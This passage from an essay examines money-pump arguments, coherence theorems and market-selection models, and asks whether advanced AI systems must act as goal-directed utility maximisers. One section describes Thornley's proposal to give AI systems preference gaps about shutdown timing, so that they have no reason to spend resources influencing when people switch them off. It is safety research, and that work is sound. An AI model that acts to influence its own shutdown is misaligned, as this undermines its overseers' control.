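She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers. Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997. If every new offer pays a dollar less than the job she holds, she could keep switching between law and poetry while her salary shrinks, without ever accepting a job she likes less than the one she gives up.

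But the would-be lawyer can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. The coffee drinker with circular preferences paid because she preferred each new cup to the one in her hand. Decision theorists call the would-be lawyer's pump non-forcing, because her preferences allow her to make the losing swaps but do not require it. Whether anyone can exploit her therefore depends on how she chooses when she has no preference between the options.

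### The theorems

Thornley rejects the claim that coherence theorems prove an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. He examined the theorems that many writers on AI cite for this claim and found none that establishes it. These writers add the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI system will not follow dominated strategies, and conclude that such a system will maximise expected utility.

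| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it leaves gaps untouched |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It has no trades or losses in it |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
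| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | The same |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky relied on, assumes that every result can be measured by a single number. A person whose preferences don't rank law against poetry can't assign such numbers to them. Thornley doesn't count money-pump arguments as theorems, because their assumptions about how the agent chooses may be false.

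One commenter on the essay objected that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The commenter uses the term loosely for proofs that an agent who follows certain principles must have a certain property, which would include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The commenter said Thornley's approach would let someone claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, merely because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. The commenter also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes believe a claim as strong as the one he attributes to them, since a very powerful AI system could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one situation that never comes up.

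The objection damages Thornley's title more than his argument. He replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does count under the looser definition but still doesn't support the first step. He denies that any theorem shows that every agent outside expected utility theory would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation, let alone often.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley's rule for escaping the money pump is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. The would-be lawyer turns down A+ when she accepts B. At the second swap the trader offers A, which she likes less than A+, so she refuses and keeps B. She has no preference between B and A+, so she hasn't ended up with anything she likes less than what she started with. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps A+.

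Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which offers will come, and she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because she likes it less than X. This could go against her preferences only if she liked Z even less than Y. But then she would like both of them less than X, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

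That proof depends on advance knowledge. Suppose she gives up A+ for B, the publisher who was going to pay her unexpectedly goes bankrupt, and she has to choose between A and unemployment. She likes both less than A+, so the rule forbids both, although she should obviously take A. The rule also covers only options she has already turned down. If she starts with A and could swap it for B, and then B for A+, keeping A means missing a sure improvement. She hasn't turned anything down before the first swap, so the rule doesn't require her to make it.

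*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that handles both cases. At each point, the agent compares whole plans for the rest of the sequence. It discards any plan that it ranks below another, along with any plan that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It then picks any remaining plan that it did not earlier rank below another.

In the original money pump, keeping A+ and ending with B are both acceptable, but swapping twice is not, because it leads to A. In the second example, swapping twice leads from A to A+, so she will not keep A. When the publisher goes bankrupt, she prefers A to unemployment, so she does not need her past choices to decide between them.

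Petersen proves that even a myopic agent avoids forcing pumps if no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference, at least when nothing is uncertain. This condition is weaker than transitivity. An agent needs the new rule and some foresight to avoid non-forcing pumps, in which it may end up with a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

The rule protects a naive agent, which picks a plan afresh at every step without considering whether it will follow through. Under uncertainty, this result requires that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Sophisticated agents are safe even without that restriction. Resolute agents are safe because they carry out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

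These proofs assume that the sequence of choices is finite and that the agent either knows how it may unfold or assigns probabilities to the possibilities. The agent must also remember which plans it passed over, or be able to work them out again. An agent that never thought of some possibility can still regret its choice when that possibility occurs, but so can an agent with complete preferences.

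### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for an agent to use its memory in this way. Thornley's reconstruction of his argument starts with the second swap, in which the agent trades B for A. The agent has no preference between the two, so accepting A cannot be irrational in itself. Gustafsson holds that the earlier chance of A+ can't make it irrational either, because the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. But the two swaps together are irrational, since they leave the agent with A when it could have had A+. If every irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, the first swap must have been irrational.

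She must therefore keep A+ whenever the alternative is going on to choose between B and A. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a second pump, which is forcing in the sense that, at each step, the agent's preferences and the requirement together compel the choice that leads to a loss. He concludes that it is irrational to have gaps in one's preferences if they can force a person to pay for what she could have kept for free.

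Resolute choosers reject the premise about what can still happen. Gustafsson's best objection to them was that keeping to a plan can mean acting against one's own preference when the time comes. That objection doesn't apply here, because the would-be lawyer has no preference between B and A when she remembers A+. She has to choose somehow, and it is hard to see why tossing a coin would be more rational than recalling what she gave up. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

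Thornley also distinguishes what rationality requires from what advanced AI systems will do. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, predicting how these systems will behave also means assuming that they ignore options they have given up. A system has good reason not to ignore those options if remembering them protects it from exploitation without making it act against its preferences.

### The agent as a committee

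*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) works out what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. It represents the agent with a set of expected utilities instead of one utility function, and the agent prefers one option to another only when every member of the set ranks it higher. For the would-be lawyer, one member might give most weight to pay and another to fulfilment. Both rank A+ above A, but they differ on how either compares with B.

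In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an agent that won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent can do better by its own preferences if it commits to filling the gaps in them.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and have the utilities in the table below. They get three chances to swap it for one with a random topping, and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, the pair could get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would also have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

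This could be a bad deal for David if swaps away from anchovy happened much more often than swaps toward it. So under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chance of anchovy then stays the same if John gives up his veto with probability 1 and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

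| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance of ending with it, no contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The only change is that 4.8 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each man's expected utility from 3.024 to 3.072. With these numbers, both would gain even if David gave up his veto for certain, but the balanced contract works for anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, whatever the sizes of their utilities.

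Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third, which is the would-be lawyer's situation. If an agent has no such trio, its options fall into groups, with no preference inside a group and a clear order between groups, so a utility function can describe it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent free to make commitments will keep filling gaps in its preferences until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

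They present this as the core of an argument, not a rigorous proof, and they list its weak points. John and David think only of the next pizza when they trade, but plan ahead when they sign the contract. They must also agree on how likely each offer is. If people could offer one specific pizza for another, John and David might benefit from accepting a mushroom pizza just to trade it later, and the contract would have to cover values that change over time.

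A more basic problem is that the contract improves only on the veto rule, which was already a poor one. Thornley had pointed out that an agent that swaps only for something it prefers will keep A even when it could trade A for B and then B for A+. An agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan that no other plan beats, so a contract can't improve on it. In the comments on his essay, Petersen asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, and not just its imagined committee members, would prefer to what it was already going to do. Wentworth thought a single agent would commit itself wherever a committee would trade, but said he had never worked through the mathematics.

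Wentworth had a better objection. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule just fills all the gaps in its preferences at once. This objection has some merit. If John and David may randomise, then every plan that no other plan beats for both of them also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, by the same geometry that underlies Wald's theorem, so they look like a utility maximiser to anyone who watches them carry out the plan.

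Petersen replied that the resemblance lasts only as long as the plan. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B may pick A+ if it gets the same choice again, so its first choice doesn't show that it prefers B. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

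The two sides care about this because Thornley wants to build AI systems with preference gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to spend resources on influencing when people switch them off. A system that filled its gaps might acquire such a reason. Petersen proves a limit on how far an agent's gaps can be filled when it meets options it never thought of, at least in sequences without chance events. Suppose an agent can compare any two jobs in law, in poetry or in farming, but no job in one field with a job in another. However many jobs it has turned down, it will always be free to choose among at least three, one from each field.

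### Sure losses and expected gains

The pizza contract improves the odds of a better pizza but doesn't guarantee one on any given evening. An agent could therefore avoid every sure loss and still do worse on average than it could have. Francis and Gustafsson isolate this possibility in a case where the would-be lawyer has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
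| Plain | Law | Poetry |
| Sweetened | Poetry and one dollar | Law and one dollar |

Whichever way the coin lands, she will have no preference between the two gambles' outcomes. Bales and colleagues have defended a version of a principle under which she may therefore choose either gamble. But the sweetened gamble gives her the same chance of each career, plus a dollar. If an employment agency chose the plain gamble for a thousand clients with her preferences, about half would become lawyers and half poets, just as with the sweetened gamble, but together they would have a thousand dollars less.

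Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should take the sweetened gamble. She gains as much fulfilment on one side of the coin as she loses on the other, and the sweetened gamble has the higher expected pay. They also offer a proof, which starts with a gamble between law and unemployment. She surely doesn't mind which side of the coin brings law, since law is better than unemployment in both respects. The same goes for a gamble between poetry and unemployment. If her preferences are transitive, and she ignores any event in which two gambles give her the same thing, then she must also be indifferent to which side brings law and which brings poetry. Swapping the two sides of the plain gamble therefore makes it no better or worse for her, and the sweetened gamble gives her the same career as the swapped one plus a dollar, whichever way the coin lands.

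If this is right, an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still collect the dollar, so the gaps don't in themselves make it forgo expected gains. A defender of the other principle could reject the proof's step about unemployment, which already lets the agent judge a gamble by its odds. But that would mean rejecting ordinary reasoning about odds even where the agent can compare everything, which seems a lot to give up. Francis and Gustafsson do not take their argument to show that gaps are rational, which they say is far from clear.

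An agent with incomplete preferences can still be exploited if it doesn't treat its choices as parts of one plan. Suppose a woman who can't compare pay with holidays gives up five days' holiday for $1,000 in January, then pays $2,000 in June to get five days back. She had no preference either time, but she is $1,000 poorer and has the same holiday as before. If she had valued a day off at $300 all along, she would have refused both deals, because five days would have been worth $1,500 to her. Without a fixed value, she has to remember the January deal when she decides in June to avoid the loss. A fixed value would remove that need, but it would also settle choices between pay and holidays on which she has no view.

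## What coherence implies about how an agent behaves

Money pumps concern what an incoherent agent can lose. Anyone who predicts that coherent machines will outperform people must also claim that we can infer something about what an agent will do from its coherence. The usual claim, which relies on results like those in Arbital's online reference page *Coherence theorems*, is that a very intelligent machine would look like a utility maximiser. Even if Thornley is wrong to reject the argument for this claim, we learn little from it, because an agent can very easily look like a utility maximiser.

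### Every behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows that some utility function fits any behaviour at all. The proof is short. Take any agent in a world without chance, and let h* be the complete history that its behaviour produces, including every action it takes. Define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history.

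No history has a utility above 1, and the agent's behaviour produces the one history that has it. The agent therefore maximises u.

If chance plays a part, the same behaviour can lead to different histories, so Shah scores each action instead. An action gets 1 if it is what the agent would do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score.

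Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left or right once a second for three seconds. Of the eight possible sequences, it happens to produce left, right, right. We can assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. An agent with this utility function ranks any lottery over the sequences by the probability of left, right, right, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms. A trader can't exploit the agent either, because it already gets the only sequence with positive utility.

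Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. None of these agents seems to have a goal, though in principle they could be intelligent. The robot, for example, might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its motors.

So if all we know about an agent is that some utility function fits its behaviour, we can't tell whether it has goals, whether it is good at reaching them, or whether it is dangerous. A common worry is that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. This makes sense if the machine pursues a slightly wrong goal, but the proof doesn't show that the machine has a goal. Shah points out that a utility function over histories is also slightly wrong if it gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his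 toe.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content when we fix the outcomes in advance. The Allais gambler violates independence because we decided beforehand that the outcomes were sums of money and asked about lotteries over them. The theorem stops constraining an agent's behavior when we watch what the agent does and then choose the outcomes to fit.

Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot on purpose. He also expects that a machine that calculates with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But these expectations are about what people build, and they don't follow from the axioms. A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the proof but argues that it misses a connection: we find it useful to model only some things as utility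 maximisers, and those are the ones that seem goal-directed. Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps us predict its moves, but we can't predict the robot's next twitch from a utility function written down after watching it twitch.

### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, bases his version of the objection on what the preferences are about. Since the axioms apply to preferences at one moment, an observer has to decide whether outcomes are states of the world at particular times or whole histories before calling a series of actions incoherent. Suppose the traveller who takes taxis from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back pays $50 for each ride. She has paid $150 to end up where she started, which seems incoherent if outcomes are states, but if they are histories, she may have wanted a round trip.

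Judging an agent's coherence by states of the world rules out some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world in the last year can show whether she succeeded, because the records may be missing or false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Judging by histories allows for both goals, but then no sequence of actions is incoherent, as Shah's proof shows.

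Ngo found further problems even when preferences are defined over states. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself, and some set of strange beliefs will justify almost any action. Agents also never return to exactly the same state. A traveller, for example, comes home older and with memories of the trip. He concluded that formal coherence predicts behaviour poorly, and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that judging it is partly subjective.

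Gustafsson faced the same difficulty with the man who would not go mountaineering, and answered it by taking a view on which differences are worth caring about. We make such judgments fairly easily in everyday cases. For example, we understand that a round trip is a waste for a commuter but not for a tourist, who travels for the trip itself.

One reply to Ngo builds such judgements into the definition of an outcome. It counts two histories as the same outcome if no person, company or training process is likely to treat them differently. Histories that differ only in the exact order of the robot's twitches are then the same outcome, so a utility function over outcomes must give them the same value. Another reply is that training would remove such preferences, because a process that scores programs on their results will give a lower score to one that runs in circles. Both replies are plausible,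 but they depend on what people want from machines and how people train them, so they support Shah's view that the case for goals has to be empirical.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell restrict what utility can depend on, and in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) they prove that coherence then has real content. Their assumptions are these:

- Time runs in steps, and the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state.
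- The agent knows the current state, and chooses its action from the state and the time alone.
- Only the state at the end has any value.

They show that some policies are optimal only if all the final states are equally good. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict one another in a way that links every final state to every other.

Suppose the traveller who was choosing among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam cares only about where she is on Saturday night. Each day she can stay put or fly to either of the other cities for free. Her choices on the last day limit what her values could be.

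| What she does on the last day | Values for which this is optimal |
|---|---|
| Stays wherever she is | All three cities equal |
| Stays in Cardiff or Bangkok, but leaves Amsterdam for Cardiff | Cardiff and Bangkok equal, Amsterdam no better |
| Always goes to Cardiff | Cardiff at least as good as the others |
| Always goes to Amsterdam | Amsterdam at least as good as the others |

If she always stays put, she picks Cardiff over Bangkok when she is in Cardiff and Bangkok over Cardiff when she is in Bangkok. Both choices can be optimal only if the two cities are equally good, and the same goes for Amsterdam. The second row also contains a contradiction, but it doesn't involve Amsterdam, so the theorem allows it.

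The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the best final value that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that it can reach next.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest such value. Suppose that at some time step it picks A over B from one state and B over A from another. The first choice requires A's value to be at least as high as B's, and the second requires the reverse, so the two values must be equal. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must therefore be equally good. If equalities like this connect all the final states, they all have the same value. Otherwise, they divide the final states into groups. The policy's remaining choices put these groups in an order without cycles, and numbering the groups in that order gives values that the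 policy maximises.

Shah's proof doesn't apply to the theorem, because the theorem assumes that nothing before the end has value. If flights cost money and the traveller wants to keep it, staying put makes sense. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence means that a utility function over some specified things fits the agent, and that it is informative when those things are far in time from the choices. An agent that fails this test can still maximise something, but only something close in time to each action, such as today's comfort. The theorem's proof involves no trader, so the result doesn't depend on anyone trying to exploit the agent.

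The restriction excludes many policies. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies* says that most policies drawn directly at random contradict themselves whatever the values are. It proposes measuring coherence with a ratio like Xu and Rivera's, which compares the chance of getting a policy under different ways of drawing rewards at random. The rewards might apply to every step, to about one step in a hundred, or only to final states.

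A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent machine's utility function to belong to the restricted class. The theorem doesn't give a reason, and it wasn't meant to. It also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent can't observe which state it is in, which is normal for any real agent.

The theorem does not show that passing the test makes an agent more likely to attain a particular goal. If the traveller prefers some cities to others, she could do better than staying put from at least one starting city. But suppose she needs to be in Cardiff and is equally likely to start in each of the three cities. If she stays put, she will be in Cardiff a third of the time, whereas always flying to Amsterdam passes the test but never gets her to Cardiff.

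### The preferences an agent actually has

Grace has two objections to Shah's argument. The first is that it addresses what coherence logically implies, but we want to know which behaviour is likely. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. The second is that the argument relies on an observer's description of the agent. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and an observer can invent a utility function for it without changing them.

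Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. An observer could suppose the program likes agreeing to offers, in which case nothing has gone wrong. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

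Grace also imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second one to drive off eventually.

She names three routes by which such conflicts could lead to more coherence:

- The agent notices its incoherent preferences and reforms them.
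- The process that produces the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success, makes it more coherent.
- Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

It is hard for an agent to make its own preferences coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, lists four requirements. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its preferences. The coffee drinker would probably not meet the second requirement, since few traders are looking to take three cents from her.

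Grace guesses that making an agent's preferences more coherent would usually make it more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of colours. With a fixed rate, it wastes less and gets more of what it already wanted. She compares the incoherent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities and spends much of its effort introducing and dropping their policies.

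Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of it. There may even have been pressure the other way, for instance if hypocrisy helps social animals. An agent that has only tendencies to act, and nothing like preferences, might have no internal pressure to become coherent. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days would have none either, because it is already coherent. Its owner might still want to change it if he values red balls the same all week.

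In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she does not explain what internal preferences are, other than tendencies to behave in certain ways. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, which dies when its points run out. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would not help in designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing that doctors should treat patients as though they had health points would still be a big step forward.

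Ngo is right that the notion is vague, but an observer can get some evidence about an agent's internal goals. If the assistant program sees its three gym deals side by side and goes back to the $5 membership, it was probably aiming for the better deal all along. If its goal is just to agree to offers, it has no reason to switch.

Shah agreed that an agent which already cares about outcomes has some reason to pursue them more consistently. He had been arguing against the earlier inference that an intelligent agent must care about something. He and Grace both think it is unknown how strong the pressure toward consistency is.

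### Why an incoherent agent would want to change

Grace's first route assumes that an incoherent agent has a reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. She isn't sure that it does, and elsewhere she explains why. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He can swap two apples for $2 and then swap the $2 for one apple. He is indifferent at each step, so his preferences imply that one apple is as good as two. By repeating the swaps, he can get from a thousand apples to one. If he thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then his preferences also imply that it is worth both one apple and two.

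In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Grace suspects that something similar happens here, at least in many cases, and that the man's preferences imply that he is indifferent between nearly everything. If so, losing apples is no worse for him than keeping them, so the loss gives him no reason to become more coherent rather than less. Similarly, the coffee drinker who we say lost three cents for nothing could say that she paid for three improvements, each worth more than a cent to her.

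Yet people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and Grace has the impression that they become more coherent over time. The most likely explanation is that they hold some preferences more firmly than others. The man is sure that he would rather have two apples than one, but he has only a rough idea of what an apple is worth in dollars. When he sees that he has lost an apple by trading at his prices, he changes the prices. The axioms don't guarantee that an agent's preferences will differ in firmness, and a machine that held all of them equally firmly would have no reason to change the prices first.

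### Whether advanced agents would have fixed goals

An agent can satisfy the axioms today and want something else tomorrow. For example, a man might train for a marathon on Monday and give it up for the piano on Tuesday. People often argue that goals would stabilize because an agent that foresees such a change can compromise with its later self. If the man knew on Monday that he would want to play the piano from Tuesday on, he could plan to run for an hour and play for an hour every day. That may satisfy both his Monday and Tuesday preferences better than giving up running for the piano. But he would have to predict what he will want and be able to stick to the plan.

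In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues that fixed goals are the wrong model for intelligent agents. A strongly coherent agent, in DragonGod's sense, chooses whatever maximises the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world. No known animal does this, since people and animals have values that influence them in some contexts and not in others. Evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent with more training or scale.

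On this view, utility is a way to compare options on particular occasions. Someone who loves dogs and diamonds can value both on a common scale to avoid wasting money that could have bought more of either, without adopting one utility function for her whole life. One commenter agreed that agents would tend to resolve conflicts among the things they care about most, but thought they would not want to maximise utility in everything, because that would go against their existing preferences.

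Others replied that the argument from animals doesn't cover what people might build. They said that agents with changeable values could still build an agent with a fixed goal, for example by adding a loop to an intelligent program so that it proposes plans, scores them against the goal and carries out the best one. Another commenter thought that humans have not become strongly coherent because building a more coherent successor is quicker than changing ourselves. DragonGod answered that we can't design such systems directly and can only search for them by training, which doesn't produce fixed goals.

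The argument from animals is decent evidence about what training tends to produce, since evolution is also a kind of search, but it is weaker evidence about what engineers could assemble if they tried. Neither side had measurements of AI models' preferences, so they mostly disagreed about which analogy to trust.

### From coherence to superior performance

To get from a coherent machine to one that beats people at reaching goals, the argument needs several more premises.

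1. The machine has preferences about outcomes in the world, and not just tendencies to act. This is empirical, since it depends on how developers build and train it.
2. Incoherent preferences would cost the machine something in situations it really meets. Money pumps prove that such situations are possible, but how common they are is an empirical question.
3. The machine, its developers or its competitors remove the incoherence, and doing so costs less than leaving it. This is empirical.
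4. The preferences that remain favour a goal that someone can state independently of the machine's choices, and they last long enough for it to make progress. This is empirical too, because the axioms are compatible with twitching and with daily changes of mind.
5. The machine has the knowledge, skill and resources to reach the goal. This is empirical and has little to do with coherence.
6. People and institutions pursuing the same goal lose more through incoherence than the machine does, even with the plans, rules and memory that protect them, and they have no other advantage that makes up for it. This is empirical.
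7. Therefore the machine reaches the goal more often, or more fully, than they do.

The fifth premise alone could explain most of the agent's advantage over humans. Suppose a chess program prefers opening A to B, B to C, and C to A, and plays whichever opening wins the first comparison it makes. It would still beat nearly everyone because it plays the rest of the game so well. We would therefore learn little about coherence from its victories over people. To find out what coherence contributes, we would have to compare the program with an equally skilled one whose preferences among the openings are consistent.

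## Models of competition, evolution and limited computation

Formal models can compare agents that have the same knowledge and resources and differ only in how they choose. They can therefore be used to examine the claim that competition weeds out incoherent agents, which is one of Grace's three routes to coherence. The usual reason, given by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, is that money pumps make an agent with circular preferences poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that behave as though they were maximising something. But the agent gets poorer only if someone profits from trading with it, and other traders will want that profit too.

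### Competition between exploiters

Suppose a woman believes that eating an apple will save her life, and would pay $10 million for one. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, points out that her mistake costs her nothing, because sellers in a competitive market charge everyone the same price for apples. She could be overcharged only if she believed that one particular farm's apples would save her, and the farmer knew it.

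Laibson applies this to money pumps with an example that we can put in terms of bread. A woman has three loaves for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. Each day she gives that day's bread full weight and later bread half weight. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the loaves she eats on the three days, today she values a plan at

ln c₁ + ½·(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and tomorrow she will value the rest of it at ln c₂ + ½·ln c₃. She doesn't foresee the change. Today she gives the last two days equal weight, and she expects to feel the same way tomorrow.

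| Loaves for days 1, 2 and 3 | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A dealer without rivals can offer her trades that she finds barely acceptable. She ends up with less bread on every day, and he keeps a third of a loaf. If several dealers compete for her business, they undercut one another until she can swap tomorrow's bread for the next day's one for one. She can then move half a loaf to the third day, change her mind and move it back without losing anything.

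Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove in general that nobody in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The proof covers people whose preferences change over time, as long as the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another day's. It doesn't cover the coffee drinker's circular preferences, though rival traders would presumably drive down the price of her swaps too.

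Trading also has costs that competition can't remove. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the work, finds that when trades are costly, a losing series of trades becomes plausible, but only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Foresight helps even without competition. If the woman with the bread had known that she would change her mind, the single dealer could not have profited from her.

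This counts against the prediction in *Agency and Coherence* that coherent agents, once common, will exploit the incoherent ones, because each exploiter can take less as their number grows. The prediction is more plausible for a single coherent agent that nobody can compete with, since it would be like the dealer without rivals.

However, competition doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 loaves for the three days, she will keep trading later bread for earlier bread at fair prices until she has eaten 3, 2 and 1. She still eats six loaves in total, but by her own preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off never trading.

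Competing firms also have little reason to correct their customers' mistakes. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half of all customers don't notice add-on fees of $90. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $55, so the careless customers pay $145, while the careful ones pay $55 and take a little trouble to avoid the fees. A rival that charges $100 with no add-on fees and explains the other banks' fees to everyone will attract nobody, because a customer who understands the fees is better off staying and avoiding them. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

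### Who ends up with the wealth

People who are never money-pumped could still slowly lose out to better traders. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which happen to act like informed maximisers prosper and expand while the rest lose resources, so economists may assume that the survivors maximise. Blume and Easley (2006) examined a similar idea in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proving that traders with accurate beliefs drive out the others if markets are complete (people can bet on every possible event), all traders are equally patient, and total output stays within fixed bounds.

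Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, model a market with two possible events, such as rain and dry weather. Each trader has logarithmic utility, consumes a fixed share of her wealth each day and bets the rest on rain and dry weather in proportion to how likely she thinks each is. The price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then the average of the traders' probabilities of rain, weighted by their wealth.

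Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann knows this, while Bob thinks the chance is 60%. A wet day multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.5/0.6, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, so one of each multiplies it by about 1.04. If they start with equal wealth and it rains on 50 of the first 100 days, Ann will have nearly eight times as much as Bob, and the price of a rain ticket will have fallen most of the way from 55 cents to 50.

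Blume and Easley combine accuracy and patience in a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ pₛ·log(pₛ/qₛ)

Here β is the weight that the trader gives to consumption one period later, pₛ is the true probability of event s, and qₛ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. In the long run, any trader whose index is below the highest one loses everything. Bob's mistake lowers his index by 0.020. But if β is 0.98 for him and 0.95 for Ann, his greater patience raises his index relative to hers by log(0.98/0.95) = 0.031. He therefore ends up with all the wealth, and prices come to reflect his mistaken beliefs.

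Accurate traders can also lose to equally patient but less accurate ones if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two traders buy an asset that will double their money. One knows this, while the other expects it to triple and so saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader holds less than 2% of the total. She has no way to bet against the optimist. If she had one, his share of the wealth would shrink toward zero instead.

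Given the true return and how much she values consumption now, the accurate trader is right to save as little as she does. She loses market share because she chooses well by her own preferences, so a trader's survival is a poor measure of whether she attained her goals.

The result also has little bearing on coherence. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, state the hypothesis as being about selection "among expected utility maximizers". Bob's preferences satisfy the axioms just as well as Ann's do, and the winners in these models differ from the losers in accuracy and patience. The 2008 survey even proves that any rule for turning past events into forecasts, however strange, is consistent with some initial set of beliefs.

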